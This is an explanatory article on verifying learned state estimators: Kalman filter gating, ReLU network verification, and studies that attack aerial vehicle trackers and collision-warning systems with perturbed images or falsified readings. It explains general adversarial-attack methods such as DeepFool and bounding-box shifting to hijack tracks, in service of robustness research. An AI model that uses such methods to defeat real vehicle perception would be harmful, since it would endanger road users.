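# Verifying neural networks in robot state estimation: heuristic search and exhaustive enumeration

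## How a learned state estimator works and what it means to verify one

State estimation means estimating quantities such as a robot's position, speed and heading from sensor readings. Planning and control methods take this state as given, but *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) points out that a robot cannot read its state directly and has to infer it from partial, noisy data. When the sensor is a camera, a neural network often does the first part of that inference. This perception network turns each image into a detection (a vehicle is at this spot) or a measurement (the centre line is 2 m to the left). A conventional algorithm, commonly a Kalman filter, then combines the measurements over time. The network and the filter together form a learned state estimator.

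Neural networks can give wrong outputs on inputs that differ only slightly from ones they handle correctly, even when their average accuracy on test images is good. Verifying a learned state estimator means establishing that no input in a stated range pushes the estimate, or the robot that acts on it, beyond a stated limit. The difficulty depends on which part of the system the limit applies to and how the network's errors change before they reach the estimate.

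### From image to estimate

*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) gives a notation for the whole chain. The robot is in a true state x, and the camera produces an observation o = p(x). An estimator q turns the observation into an estimate x̂ = q(o, e), where e is the error introduced by perception. A controller π then picks an action u = π(x̂), which changes x, and the camera produces the next observation from the new state.

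When several objects are in view, the network returns a set of candidate detections. *Formal Verification of Robustness and Resilience of Learning-Enabled State Estimation Systems* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) uses as its case study a system that tracks vehicles in aerial video and chooses the candidate nearest to the vehicle's position as predicted by the filter. The network can misplace the vehicle or miss it altogether. If it misses the vehicle, the system may choose a different vehicle instead.

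### The Kalman filter and its gate

A Kalman filter is a recursive estimator. It keeps only the latest estimate s and a covariance P, which measures how uncertain that estimate is, and it revises both at every time step. Without the time indices, the prediction step is

ŝ = F s,  P̂ = F P Fᵀ + Q

where F describes how the state moves on in one step and Q is the uncertainty that the motion adds. When a measurement z arrives, the update step follows:

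y = z − H ŝ,  S = H P̂ Hᵀ + R,  K = P̂ Hᵀ S⁻¹

s = ŝ + K y,  P = (I − K H) P̂

H extracts the part of the state that the sensor measures, and R is the covariance of the measurement noise. The innovation y is the difference between the actual and the predicted measurement, and S is its covariance. The gain K sets how far the estimate moves towards the measurement.

For example, if the state and the measurement are both a single position in metres, H = 1 and every matrix is a number. The filter predicts 10 m and the network measures 14 m, each with variance 4. The innovation is 4 m, with variance 4 + 4 = 8. The gain is 4/8 = 0.5, so the new estimate is 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 12 m, with variance (1 − 0.5) × 4 = 2. The estimate is halfway between the prediction and the measurement because they were equally uncertain, and its variance is lower than either of theirs.

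Many filters also estimate speed. *A simple derivation of the Kalman filter* (2026) uses the example of a robot that moves along a line at about 4 m/s and gets a position reading every half second. The sensor measures only position, but the update also corrects the speed estimate, because a robot that is further along than predicted was probably moving faster than estimated. A false position can therefore lead to a false speed estimate.

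Trackers usually add a gate, which rejects measurements too far from the prediction. *Controlled Tracking in Urban Terrain* (2018) gives the test as yᵀ S⁻¹ y < g². In one dimension, this means that the innovation must be smaller in magnitude than g times its standard deviation. Huang and colleagues set the limit at 2. In the worked example, the standard deviation is √8 ≈ 2.83 m, so the gate extends 5.66 m either side of the prediction, from 4.34 m to 15.66 m. It accepts the reading of 14 m, at 1.41 standard deviations, but would reject one of 17 m, at 2.47. If the noise is Gaussian, as the filter assumes, a limit of 2 also rejects about 5% of valid readings in one dimension and about 14% in two.

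If no measurement passes the gate, the tracker of Huang and colleagues skips the update, so the uncertainty grows and the gate widens. Suppose the estimate is 10 m, the filter models the target as stationary, each motion step adds 2 to the variance, and the network keeps outputting 17 m. That reading falls outside the gate three times, as the half-width grows from 5.66 m to 6.32 m and then 6.93 m. On the fourth attempt the half-width is 7.48 m and the reading passes. The prediction's variance has reached 10 by then, which raises the gain to 0.71, and the estimate jumps from 10 m to 15 m. Huang and colleagues stop tracking once the uncertainty exceeds a preset value, because the search window can otherwise become unreasonably large.

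### When a network error reaches the estimate

An error in the network's output need not cause an equally large error in the estimate. The gate may reject the faulty reading, and if it doesn't, the gain reduces the reading's effect. With the target at 10 m, the false reading of 14 m moves the estimate by only 2 m, and later correct readings cut the error to 1 m and then to 0.5 m. A missed detection may do no harm at first, because the estimator can continue from its prediction. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, calculated that under common settings, at 30 frames a second, an attack that only hides an object must succeed on about 60 consecutive frames before the tracker drops the object.

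A sequence of errors can still lead the estimate far off, because the gate compares each reading with the prediction rather than with the true position. Suppose the target stays at 10 m and each reading lies 5 m beyond the current prediction: 15 m, 17.5 m, 20 m, 22.5 m. All four pass the 5.66 m gate, and the estimate moves to 12.5 m, 15 m, 17.5 m and 20 m. The gate would have rejected 22.5 m as a first reading. The estimate is now 10 m wrong, and the gate hinders recovery because it rejects the next nine correct readings and accepts only the tenth.

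Fewer and smaller errors can throw off a filter that also estimates speed. A few readings that shift consistently to one side give the track a false sideways speed, and the prediction then keeps drifting without further errors. Jia and colleagues exploited this by replacing the box that a detector draws around a car with a slightly shifted one. On average, two or three such frames detached the track from the car.

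Four innovations in a row at +1.77 standard deviations, as in the example above, would be unlikely by chance, so a monitor that checks successive innovations together might catch such a run. It has to be separate from the gate, which tests each reading alone, and it has to allow for the gate's effect on the data. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025) shows that gating shrinks the spread of the accepted innovations even when all the filter's assumptions hold. For a gate of 2 standard deviations in one dimension, their variance is about 77% of the nominal S.

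### Networks, properties and violations

Much of the verification literature concerns ReLU networks. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants and replaces every negative result with zero: z′ = max(0, W z + b). The final layer often omits the max. Since max(0, ·) has two straight pieces, the whole network is piecewise linear. For any fixed choice of which neurons are on (positive) and which are off (zero), the output is a linear function of the input.

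Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, define the verification problem as checking whether a network f maps every x in an input region X to an output f(x) in a set Y. For example, X might contain every image in which no pixel differs by more than ε from a given photograph, and Y every position within 1.5 m of the right one. A violation, or counterexample, is an x in X for which f(x) falls outside Y. Such an X contains effectively infinitely many images, so the network cannot be run on all of them.

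A property of this kind concerns the network alone and is usually called open-loop. *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2022) contrasts it with closed-loop verification, in which the network controls a dynamical system that must reach a goal and avoid unsafe regions. Tran and Xiang (2020), in *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems*, make the same distinction, noting that specifications usually constrain the network's outputs in the open-loop case and the states of the physical system in the closed-loop case. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, express the "avoid" part of a closed-loop property as the requirement that, at every step from 0 to T, the set of states reachable from the permitted starting states must not overlap the set of states that are unsafe at that step.

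Closed-loop properties are generally harder to prove. A wrong estimate changes the robot's action, which changes its position and therefore the next image, so a verifier has to follow the error through the whole loop. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) describes two strategies. One unrolls the loop for a fixed number of steps, and the other replaces the system with a discrete abstraction, which can cover runs of unlimited length.

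A tracker that only observes is an intermediate case. Its filter passes each error on to the next step, so verifying a property of single images is not enough. But its estimates do not steer anything, so they do not affect the incoming images.

An open-loop proof can still lead to a bound on the estimate. Suppose a verifier has shown that the network's reading is never more than 1 m off, and the gain is 0.5. After each update, the error is at most half the old error plus 0.5 m, so an estimate that starts within 1 m of the truth stays within 1 m, as long as the motion model is right. *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural KKL Observers* (Berin-Costain, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar bound for learned observers, which are deterministic relatives of the Kalman filter. The bound depends only on quantities that a network verifier can certify over a prescribed region,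 and the paper extends it to bounded measurement noise.

### Proved, refuted, undecided

A verifier can return three answers. Either it has proved the property, or it has refuted it with a violation, or it cannot decide. A network with one input and two hidden neurons is enough to produce all three. Let the input x, say a change in brightness, range from 0 to 2, and let the output be a position error in metres:

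y = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1)

A quick method bounds each neuron separately. The first neuron lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so y lies between −1 and 2. That proves the property y ≤ 2.5. The property y ≤ 0.8 is false because the input x = 1 gives y = 1. The quick method can't decide y ≤ 1.5, because its upper bound of 2 exceeds the limit. No input produces a value that high, since above x = 1 the two neurons rise together and their increases cancel. Splitting the input region at x = 1 proves the property. Below 1, the second neuron is off and y = x. Above 1, both neurons are on and y = x − (x − 1) = 1, so y never exceeds 1 anywhere in the region.

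A method is sound if it reports a property as proved only when the property holds. Loose bounds don't make a method unsound, but they leave more cases undecided. They can also raise false alarms, which *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) describes as cases where the bound crosses the limit but no real input makes the output cross it. A complete verifier is a sound method that, given enough time, always ends with either a proof or a real violation. The quick method above is sound but incomplete, and splitting makes it complete. All the methods in the survey by Liu and colleagues are sound, but only some are complete, because the others use approximation to run faster.

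Both words describe algorithms, and the programs that implement them can fall short. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest that gives 10 points for a correct proof or a correct violation, 0 for an undecided case, and −150 for a wrong answer. If tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply the input that causes it. In the main track, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked its counterexample. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 such answers. The winner, α,β-CROWN, gave one and settled 3,164 instances. Part of the problem is that many verification algorithms assume exact real numbers while networks run in floating point, so a violation very close to the limit can appear or vanish depending on the software that runs the network.

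A complete verifier is guaranteed to settle a question only if it has enough time, and it can run out of time even on classifiers of small images. Ladner and colleagues also describe a run of α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness questions about six such classifiers, with 1,000 seconds allowed for each question. It left 2,994 questions undecided, including 14% of the questions about the worst network.

### Enumeration and two kinds of heuristic

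Exhaustive enumeration checks every case of a finite model. If it finishes, it gives a definite answer, but only about what the model includes. A network's input region is not a finite list, so enumeration needs a finite set of choices instead, such as the few detections that a tracker could adopt at each step.

A complete verifier also accounts for every case, but it may not examine most of them individually. The example above covered infinitely many inputs with two linear pieces. The ACAS Xu networks, a standard test set from aircraft collision avoidance, have 300 neurons each, which allows up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) on-off patterns. According to Ladner and colleagues, the original checks on these networks took from seconds to days, and some did not finish. Those that finished cannot have checked that many patterns one by one. A bound that holds over a large block of inputs covers every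 pattern in the block at once.

The word "heuristic" has two uses in this field, with opposite consequences for the strength of a result. In a heuristic search, a rule of thumb decides which inputs to try, and the search stops when it finds a violation or runs out of budget. Adversarial attacks work this way. Zhang and colleagues observe that testing and attacks deal with one input at a time, so they can never cover the whole input space. A violation found this way is as conclusive as one found by any other method, because anyone can confirm it by running the system on that input. If the search finds nothing, the property may hold, or the rule of thumb may have missed the inputs that violate it.

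A heuristic can also set the order of an exhaustive search. In branch and bound, which splits a problem into parts and discards each part whose bounds already settle it, a heuristic can choose which part to examine next. Zhang and colleagues start with the part that seems most likely to contain a violation, judging by how badly its bound fails and how many splits produced it. In their small illustration, two open parts have bounds of −1.8 and −2, both inconclusive because they are negative. Taking the −2 part first leads to a violation sooner and saves two slow bound computations. Over 690 problems, their ordering gave speed-ups of up to 25 times on networks that read handwritten digits and up to 80 times on networks that classify small colour photographs. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (2025) applies the same idea with a different search rule,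 and the "branching heuristic" that Akinwande and colleagues describe picks the neuron or input dimension to split. A bad choice in any of these methods slows the search, but it cannot make the verifier miss a violation and report a proof, because the verifier discards a part only after a sound bound shows that it contains no violation.

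## What attacks and tests on trackers have found

In a heuristic search for violations, as in an experiment, researchers choose a system, a rule for altering its inputs and a measure of damage, then run the search and record what happens. Work on trackers draws on the methods of security researchers, who look for the smallest image change that causes an error, and of software testers, who generate inputs that exercise as much of the network as possible and then check whether any of them caused an error.

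### How an attack moves an image to a decision boundary

A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, one for each label, separated by decision boundaries. Let f(x) be the margin by which the original label wins on image x, so f is positive inside that label's region and zero on its boundary. An attacker looks for a small change r that makes f(x + r) negative. The gradient ∇f(x), which the attacker can compute with the same procedure that trains the network, gives the rate at which the margin changes with each pixel.

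The fast gradient sign method uses the gradient once, shifting every pixel by the same amount ε, up or down depending on the gradient's sign at that pixel. This is quick but wasteful, because pixels that hardly matter change as much as those that matter most.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, take account of the gradient's size as well. If the margin were linear, f(x) = wᵀx + b, the boundary would be flat and the shortest way to it would be perpendicular:

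r = −f(x) w / ‖w‖²

A real network's boundary is curved, so DeepFool treats the network as linear around the current image and takes this step with ∇f(x) in place of w. It then recomputes the gradient at the new image and repeats until the label changes. With more than two labels, it estimates the distance to the boundary of every other label and steps towards the nearest. The steps often end on the boundary, so DeepFool increases the total change by 2% to cross it.

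In tests, DeepFool usually needed fewer than three steps. On GoogLeNet, a large photograph classifier, its average change was 0.19% of the image's magnitude, against 4.7% for the fast gradient sign method. DeepFool took 800 milliseconds per image, and the fast gradient sign method took 80. Part of the difference in the size of the changes arose because the fast gradient sign method used a single perturbation size, ε, for the whole dataset. That ε was large enough to fool 90% of the images, and many images would have needed less.

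DeepFool can still miss the nearest boundary. Take a margin with one input and one ReLU neuron:

f(x) = 3 − x − 8 max(0, −0.5 − x)

At x = 0 the margin is 3 and the neuron is off. The gradient is −1, so DeepFool moves right to x = 3, overshoots by 2% and stops at 3.06, where the label has changed. Below x = −0.5, however, the neuron switches on and the margin falls steeply, reaching zero at x = −1. The nearest boundary is therefore 1 away, but DeepFool returns a distance of about 3. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm is greedy and might not find the smallest change, and *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) classes it as a heuristic.

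### Tests that aim for coverage

Software engineers often measure how much of a program their tests have run. In *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2018) applied this idea to neural networks with a tool called DeepConcolic, which combines running the network on actual inputs ("concrete") with reasoning about its equations ("symbolic").

The tool works towards a coverage criterion, which is a list of requirements that the set of tests must meet. The coverage score is the percentage met. Neuron coverage requires that every hidden neuron be on in at least one test. Sign-sign coverage adapts a rule from safety-critical software. For each pair of neurons in adjacent layers, it requires two inputs between which both neurons switch on or off, but no other neuron in the first neuron's layer does. Boundary coverage requires tests that push each neuron's value above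 a set upper limit and below a set lower one.

For neuron coverage, DeepConcolic finds a neuron that no test has turned on and the existing test that comes closest to turning it on. It fixes the earlier layers' on-off pattern to match that test and requires the chosen neuron to be on. With the pattern fixed, those layers are linear, so a standard solver can find the nearest input that meets the requirement. The tool keeps the new input if it is close enough to an image with a known label. A separate final check counts a test as an adversarial example if the network labels it differently from the nearest known image.

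Tests with high neuron coverage varied widely in how often they found errors. On handwritten digits, Sun and colleagues reached 97.6% coverage when they limited the change to each pixel, and 13.9% of the tests were adversarial examples. When they limited the number of pixels changed instead, coverage was 95.9%, but only 0.5% of the tests were adversarial examples. On small colour photographs, limiting the number of pixels produced the higher rate, 5.6% compared with 0.8%.

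The one-neuron margin above shows how full coverage can miss an error. The neuron is off at x = 0, and the nearest input that turns it on is x = −0.5, where the margin is 3.5 and the label is still correct. Testing these two inputs gives 100% neuron coverage and includes both possible on-off patterns, yet every input below −1 gets the wrong label. Each test checks only one point of a linear piece, and the error can be elsewhere on the same piece. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, makes the related criticism that concolic testing relies on neuron activations, which are a relatively shallow representation of what a network does.

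### The aerial vehicle tracker

The tracker that later studies tested and verified works on video from the WPAFB 2009 dataset, named after Wright-Patterson Air Force Base. Six aerial cameras filmed an area of about 35 square kilometres, and the dataset's makers stitched their pictures into single frames. The video has 1,025 frames, at 1.25 frames a second. In the version these studies used, each frame measures 12,000 by 10,000 pixels, and a vehicle usually occupies less than 10 by 10 pixels.

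A vehicle that small is hard to recognise by appearance, so the detector looks for movement. Zhou and Maskell (2019), in *Detecting and Tracking Small Moving Objects in Wide Area Motion Imagery (WAMI)*, designed it in three stages:

1. Background subtraction. The detector aligns the last few frames with the current one to cancel the camera's motion, and takes the median brightness at each pixel as the background. Pixels that differ from the background by more than a threshold form candidate blobs. The threshold is low, so that faint vehicles get through along with many false alarms from changing light, imperfect alignment and the apparent shift of tall buildings.
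2. The classifying network. This network receives a 21 by 21 pixel window from the current frame and the same window from the three frames before, and decides whether it contains a moving object. A road that was empty and then has something on it is a useful clue that a single frame would not give.
3. The locating network. If a blob is too large for one vehicle, or very close to another blob, a second network takes a 45 by 45 window from the same four frames. It outputs a 15 by 15 map whose peaks mark the vehicles' positions.

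On full test images, about 94% of the detections were real moving vehicles, and the detector found about 89% of the vehicles present. So even without an attacker, the tracker must handle missed detections for roughly one vehicle in nine.

Zhou and Maskell passed the detections to a filter that follows many targets at once. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Reliability Validation of Learning Enabled Vehicle Tracking*, replaced that filter with a single Kalman filter that follows one vehicle. Its state is the vehicle's position and velocity in the image, and its motion model assumes nearly constant velocity. The user supplies a starting point, and the initial velocity is zero. In each frame the filter uses the detection nearest to its prediction, provided it falls within the gate of 2 standard deviations.

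With the suggested noise settings, the filter equations give the gate a radius of about 17 pixels once a track has settled. The radius grows to about 25 pixels after one frame without an accepted detection, and to about 34, 45 and 57 after two, three and four. The larger gate helps the tracker recover a vehicle that has moved unexpectedly, but in traffic it is also more likely to contain other vehicles. Frames are 0.8 seconds apart, and Zhou and Maskell allow for vehicles moving up to 35 pixels from one frame to the next.

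### Attacking a few frames of a track

Sun and colleagues asked whether errors in the networks always cause errors in the track, and whether the networks and filter together behave in ways that testing the networks alone would not reveal. They assumed an attacker who can slightly alter the images before they reach the networks, and used DeepConcolic to generate alterations meant to make the detector miss the tracked vehicle.

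The researchers sampled tracks of up to 30 frames, or 24 seconds, and attacked one to four consecutive frames, starting between frames 5 and 20. They chose consecutive frames because the tracker had proved more sensitive to several misses in a row. To compare an attacked track with the original, they used four measures based on the distance between the two positions in each frame: the total, the average, the maximum, and the number of frames where the distance exceeded a tolerance. They call the system reliable on a video if no sufficiently small image change can push the chosen measure above a limit.

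The study describes tests of both the classifying and the locating network, but it is unclear how DeepConcolic was applied to the locating one. *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (2021), a guide to the tool, limits it to feed-forward classifiers and excludes regression networks such as the locating one, though it adds that the approach can often be extended to them. The results probably apply mainly to the classifying network.

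Some attacks pulled the track away from the vehicle. The paper plots the deviating tracks but gives no distances in pixels or metres, and it doesn't report how many tracks were tried or what share of the attacks succeeded. Readers therefore can't tell from it how often or how badly the tracker fails. One track is still enough to establish each of its two main findings, because both are only claims that something can happen.

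First, the system can recover from some network errors. On one track, an attack on frames 11 and 12 caused a smaller deviation than an attack on frames 5 and 6, and the tracker eventually returned to the original path. The networks failed on the attacked frames, but the filter kept predicting and later picked up the right vehicle again. Testing the networks alone would have shown the same kind of failure in both attacks.

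Attacking more frames can do less damage. On one track, an attack on frames 9 and 10 caused a larger deviation than one on frames 9, 10 and 11. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the parts of the tracker other than the networks. Under the tracker's rules, one possible explanation is that two missed detections make it switch to a neighbouring vehicle, and altering the third frame hides that neighbour too. The tracker then coasts for a frame with a wider gate, and the original vehicle may be the nearest detection in the next frame.

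Whatever the cause on that track, the result shows that a tester can't try only the longest attack and assume that shorter ones are milder. This is one reason to enumerate the attacked tracks, as Huang and colleagues later did.

### How much protection a filter gives

Earlier studies of attacks on driving systems addressed the same question and reached different conclusions. Much of the disagreement goes back to an experiment by Jia and colleagues, who compared hiding a car from the detector with shifting the box around it. They used 20 driving clips. In ten, the attack was meant to make a parked car appear to move into the road, and in the other ten, to make the car ahead appear to move out of it. An attack counted as successful if, after it stopped, the car's real detections no longer matched any existing track.

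With three attacked frames, the shifting attack succeeded nearly every time and the hiding attack at most about 25% of the time. With one attacked frame, the shifting attack succeeded in 30% or 50% of cases, depending on how much measurement noise the filter assumed. The effects can outlast the attack. At the recommended settings for 30 frames a second, the false track can persist for two seconds, and the real car can be missing from the tracker's output for a fifth of a second. Jia and colleagues altered recorded video rather than real cars, and they picked the 20 clips by hand from 100, so the success rates apply to scenes that suited the attack.

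Li and Velipasalar (2020), in *Weighted Average Precision*, concluded from this work that a Kalman filter "raises the bar" for attackers, although strong and consistent attacks still get through. Yoon, Jafarnejadsani and Voulgaris (2021), in *Learning Image Attacks toward Vision Guided Autonomous Vehicles*, concluded from the same work that the filter had not made the system more robust, because an attacker does not have to alter more images to attack the system with a filter than to attack the detector alone.

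Both readings are partly right because they concern different errors. With the filter, an attacker who only hides an object must attack about 60 frames instead of one, while an attacker who can shift the detection in a consistent direction needs only two or three.

In *Sequential Attacks on Kalman Filter-based Forward Collision Warning Systems* (2020), Ma, Sharp and colleagues objected that a briefly hijacked track might never affect what the vehicle does. They studied a complete warning system in a driving simulator. A Kalman filter combines camera and radar readings of the car ahead, a rule turns the estimate into a green, yellow or red light, and a simulated driver brakes 1.2 seconds after the light turns red. The attacker could falsify the camera readings but not the radar readings.

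In one scenario, a car travelling at 27 m/s approaches another at 17 m/s. Without an attack, the driver begins braking with 14.57 m left and needs 12.76 m. The attack delayed the red warning light by half a second, which left 9.58 m, too little to avoid a crash. In the other scenario, the attacker tried to cause a false alarm so that the driver would brake unnecessarily and be hit from behind. When the attacker could falsify readings only during the planned alarm, the attack failed in the first three of the alarm's 40 time steps and the cars did not collide. When the attacker could start 1.25 seconds earlier, only the first step failed and the cars collided. The filter's estimate depends partly on past readings, which dilutes a sudden false reading but also lets an attacker build up an error in advance.

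However, the attack needed large errors. To delay the warning for the full half second, the attacker had to be able to change a camera reading by up to 18 m or 18 m/s, in a scene where the true difference in speed was 10 m/s. With a limit of 14 m or 14 m/s, the attack did not suppress the warning at any of its ten steps. Ma and colleagues altered the readings directly and left open whether a change to the image could produce the same errors. Their experiment shows that untouched radar is not a complete defence, but not that an attacker with access only to the image could cause the crash.

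### A sustained attack on four trackers

In *Adversarial Tracking*, Wu, Chan and colleagues (2026) tested whether conventional components such as the Kalman filter lessen the effect of attacks on the detector. They paired two detectors (YOLOv3 and YOLOv4) with four trackers (SORT, Deep SORT, Strong SORT and OC-SORT) and ran them in simulated traffic on seven maps. The main attack altered 300 consecutive frames on each map, computing a new perturbation for every frame from the previous one. It was designed to fill the image with small, high-confidence detections of objects that were not there.

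HOTA, one of the study's metrics, is the square root of the product of two scores, one for how well a system detects objects and one for how consistently it keeps their identities. With the YOLOv3 detector, HOTA fell under attack from between 53.45% and 56.19%, depending on the tracker, to between 14.85% and 17.03%. With YOLOv4, it fell to between 25.06% and 26.86%. HOTA under attack differed by about two percentage points between trackers and about ten between detectors.

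MOTA, an older score, is 1 minus the ratio of errors to true objects, where errors are misses, false detections and switched identities. It has no lower limit, and in the worst case it fell to −772.60%, or nearly nine errors for every true object, most of them false detections.

These figures are consistent with the finding that a tracker can absorb some errors. Sun and colleagues attacked at most four frames and followed one vehicle, while Wu and colleagues attacked for 300 frames and scored the whole scene. In the first frames of the longer attack, when false detections were still rare, the trackers were largely unaffected. HOTA and MOTA also penalise false objects, so they can fall sharply even when the tracker still follows the real vehicles. A third score, which measures only whether identities stay consistent, also fell, but it counts false tracks too. Wu and colleagues showed that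 attacking the detector is enough to ruin the output as a whole, but their scores don't isolate how far the filter protected any one vehicle's estimate.

A second attack applied a single perturbation, computed on one of the maps, to all frames. It did less damage, partly because many of the false detections were of birds (with YOLOv3) or chairs (with YOLOv4), which a system that tracks only vehicles would often discard.

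### What a found violation proves, and what a failed search leaves open

A single track pushed beyond this tracker's limit by a small image change disproves the claim that no such change can do so. An image that makes the classifying network miss a vehicle disproves only the network's robustness, unless the track also goes too far off, which didn't happen on some tracks. In the collision-warning study, the violation begins with false readings, so it disproves only a claim about the filter and the warning rule. Extending the result to the camera would require an image that produces those readings.

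A search that finds nothing gives a much weaker result, because the outcome depends on how good the search was. In the DeepConcolic experiments, Sun and colleagues also looked for pairs of similar digit images that produced sharply different responses from a network. For one image, the highest ratio of output change to input change was 3.23 among a million random pairs, while a directed search found 10.38. Random testing alone would have overstated the network's stability by a factor of about three.

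Weak attacks can mislead people about whether a defence works. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues retrained a network on adversarial images and measured its robustness during retraining with both the fast gradient sign method and DeepFool. The fast gradient sign method, the weaker of the two, exaggerated the benefit of retraining and missed an initial loss of robustness that DeepFool detected. DeepFool can also overestimate robustness, though to a lesser degree, because the smallest change an attack finds is only an upper limit on the smallest change that would fool the network. Measuring the gap between the two requires a method that can prove the true minimum.

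## Listing every attacked track: the aerial vehicle tracker

A longer attack on the aerial tracker can do less damage than a shorter one, so testing only some attacks may miss the worst. In *Practical Verification of Neural Network Enabled State Estimation System for Robotics*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2020) therefore listed every track that an attacker could cause by hiding vehicles from the detector during a few chosen frames. Their conference paper covers robustness, the track's ability to stay near its original course under attack. The extended version (Huang and colleagues, 2020, last revised in March 2024) adds resilience, the track's ability to return to that course afterwards, and tests two changes to the tracker. The experiments below come from the extended version.

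### From a hidden detection to a tree of tracks

The tracker adopts the nearest detection in its gate, so an attacker who wants it to adopt a more distant one has to hide every detection that is nearer. Take the filter from the earlier worked example, which predicts 10 m, has a gain of 0.5 and accepts readings up to 5.66 m away. Suppose the network reports the target at 10.4 m and two other vehicles at 13 m and 15 m, and that hiding them takes image changes of size 3, 4 and 5. The attacker can bring about four outcomes:

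| Detections hidden | Reading adopted | New estimate | Attack cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10.4 m | 10.2 m | 0 |
| 10.4 m | 13 m | 11.5 m | 3 |
| 10.4 m and 13 m | 15 m | 12.5 m | 3 + 4 = 7 |
| all three | none | 10 m | 3 + 4 + 5 = 12 |

There are eight ways to hide some, all or none of three detections, but the four left out of the table each hide at least one detection unnecessarily. For example, hiding only the vehicle at 15 m has an attack cost of 5 and changes nothing, because the tracker still adopts the reading at 10.4 m. In the last row, the filter skips its update and the gate widens.

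Huang and colleagues express these choices as a labelled transition system, a standard verification model made up of states and labelled arrows between them. A state is the filter's estimate and its covariance. The covariance must be included because it sets the next frame's gate and gain, so two tracks at the same position can have different options. Each state has one outgoing arrow for each detection the tracker could adopt and another for adopting none. The Kalman filter is deterministic, so a state and a detection determine the next state.

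Each arrow also carries the cost of hiding its own detection, and the arrows that leave a state are in order of distance from the prediction. If z₁, z₂, z₃ and so on are the detections from nearest to farthest, and c(z) is the cost of hiding z, then making the tracker adopt zⱼ costs

c(z₁) + c(z₂) + … + c(zⱼ₋₁)

Following the arrows over several frames produces a tree, in which every route from the root to a leaf is one possible track.

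The tree is finite because the detector reports separate points, and the gate excludes most of them. In a single frame, even an attacker with no limit on image changes can only choose among the detections inside the gate. Huang and colleagues give an example in which hiding the three nearest detections had a cost of 10.47. Hiding a fourth raised the cost to 20.58 and made the tracker adopt the most distant detection in the gate, but the track did not move much further away.

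### Robustness and resilience as minimisation problems

Let dₖ be the distance at step k between the estimate on the original track and the estimate on the attacked one, and let e be the last step. Robustness becomes the problem

minimise the attack cost, subject to d₀ + d₁ + … + dₑ > ε

where ε is the largest total deviation that the user will tolerate. The solution is the cheapest attack that does unacceptable damage, so a high value indicates a robust tracker. For a yes-or-no answer, the user names a budget θ, and the tracker passes if the minimum cost is greater than θ.

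The resilience problem leaves cost out:

minimise the largest dₖ, subject to dₑ > ε′

Here ε′ is the largest deviation acceptable at the end of the track. The solution is the track with the smallest maximum deviation among those that end more than ε′ off course. Any attacked track whose deviation always stayed below that maximum must have recovered by the end.

In an earlier revision, Huang and colleagues defined dₖ as the difference between the image patches where the tracker found its detections on the original and attacked tracks. Two similar cars at opposite ends of the frame would count as close under that measure, so the later switch to distances between estimates was an improvement. One inconsistency remains, because the definition of attack cost adds up the costs of the attacked steps, but the published pseudocode also divides by the length of the attack. This doesn't change the ranking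 of attacks on the same frames, but it could mislead a reader who compares the costs of attacks of different lengths.

### The enumeration

The algorithm first runs the tracker on the unaltered video to get the original track, and uses the state just before the attack as the root of the tree. At each attacked step, it takes every current leaf, lists the detections near the prediction, runs the Kalman filter once for each detection, and attaches the results as new leaves with their costs. This is a breadth-first search, so it finishes one time step before starting the next. It stores every state it computes, so when several tracks begin the same way, it computes their common beginning only once.

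After the last attacked step, the algorithm continues every track to the end of the video clip without further attacks. It can't discard a track that looks harmless partway through, because the final deviation is known only at the end. The number of tracks can grow exponentially with the number of attacked steps.

A second algorithm divides the finished tracks into those that break the limit and those that don't. It returns the lowest value in the first group, which is the solution to the optimisation problem. From the second group it picks a "representative" track, the one with the highest value below that minimum. For robustness, this is the largest harmless attack that is smaller than the smallest harmful one.

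The conference paper seems to have included a heuristic search as well. Huang (2022), a co-author of the paper, reproduces one of its figures in the talk *Towards Certification of Deep Learning*. The figure's three panels are labelled "Heuristic search", "Verification" and "Enumeration of all possible Tracks". The talk doesn't explain how the heuristic worked, and the extended version of the paper describes only the enumeration.

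### One scene in full

Huang and colleagues used tracks of up to 20 steps and attacks that began between steps 4 and 12. They give complete results for one vehicle, attacked at steps 6, 7 and 8. The enumeration produced 17 tracks, including the original. They limited total deviation to 120 and final deviation to 1, presumably in pixels, since the tracker works in pixel coordinates. Over 20 steps, a total of 120 allows an average deviation of 6 pixels per step, more than half the length of a typical vehicle in the video.

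Ten of the 17 tracks, in order of cost, are:

| Track | Attack cost | Total deviation | Largest deviation | Final deviation | Limits broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (original) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | none |
| 10 | 3.10 | 24.75 | 14.53 | 0.01 | none |
| 11 | 6.81 | 530.24 | 53.65 | 53.65 | both |
| 9 | 9.91 | 115.58 | 26.05 | 0.06 | none |
| 16 | 11.65 | 5,467.95 | 936.98 | 936.98 | both |
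| 17 | 11.82 | 2,430.17 | 220.95 | 210.13 | both |
| 3 | 12.63 | 7.23 | 4.42 | 0.01 | none |
| 2 | 19.44 | 103.17 | 26.62 | 0.07 | none |
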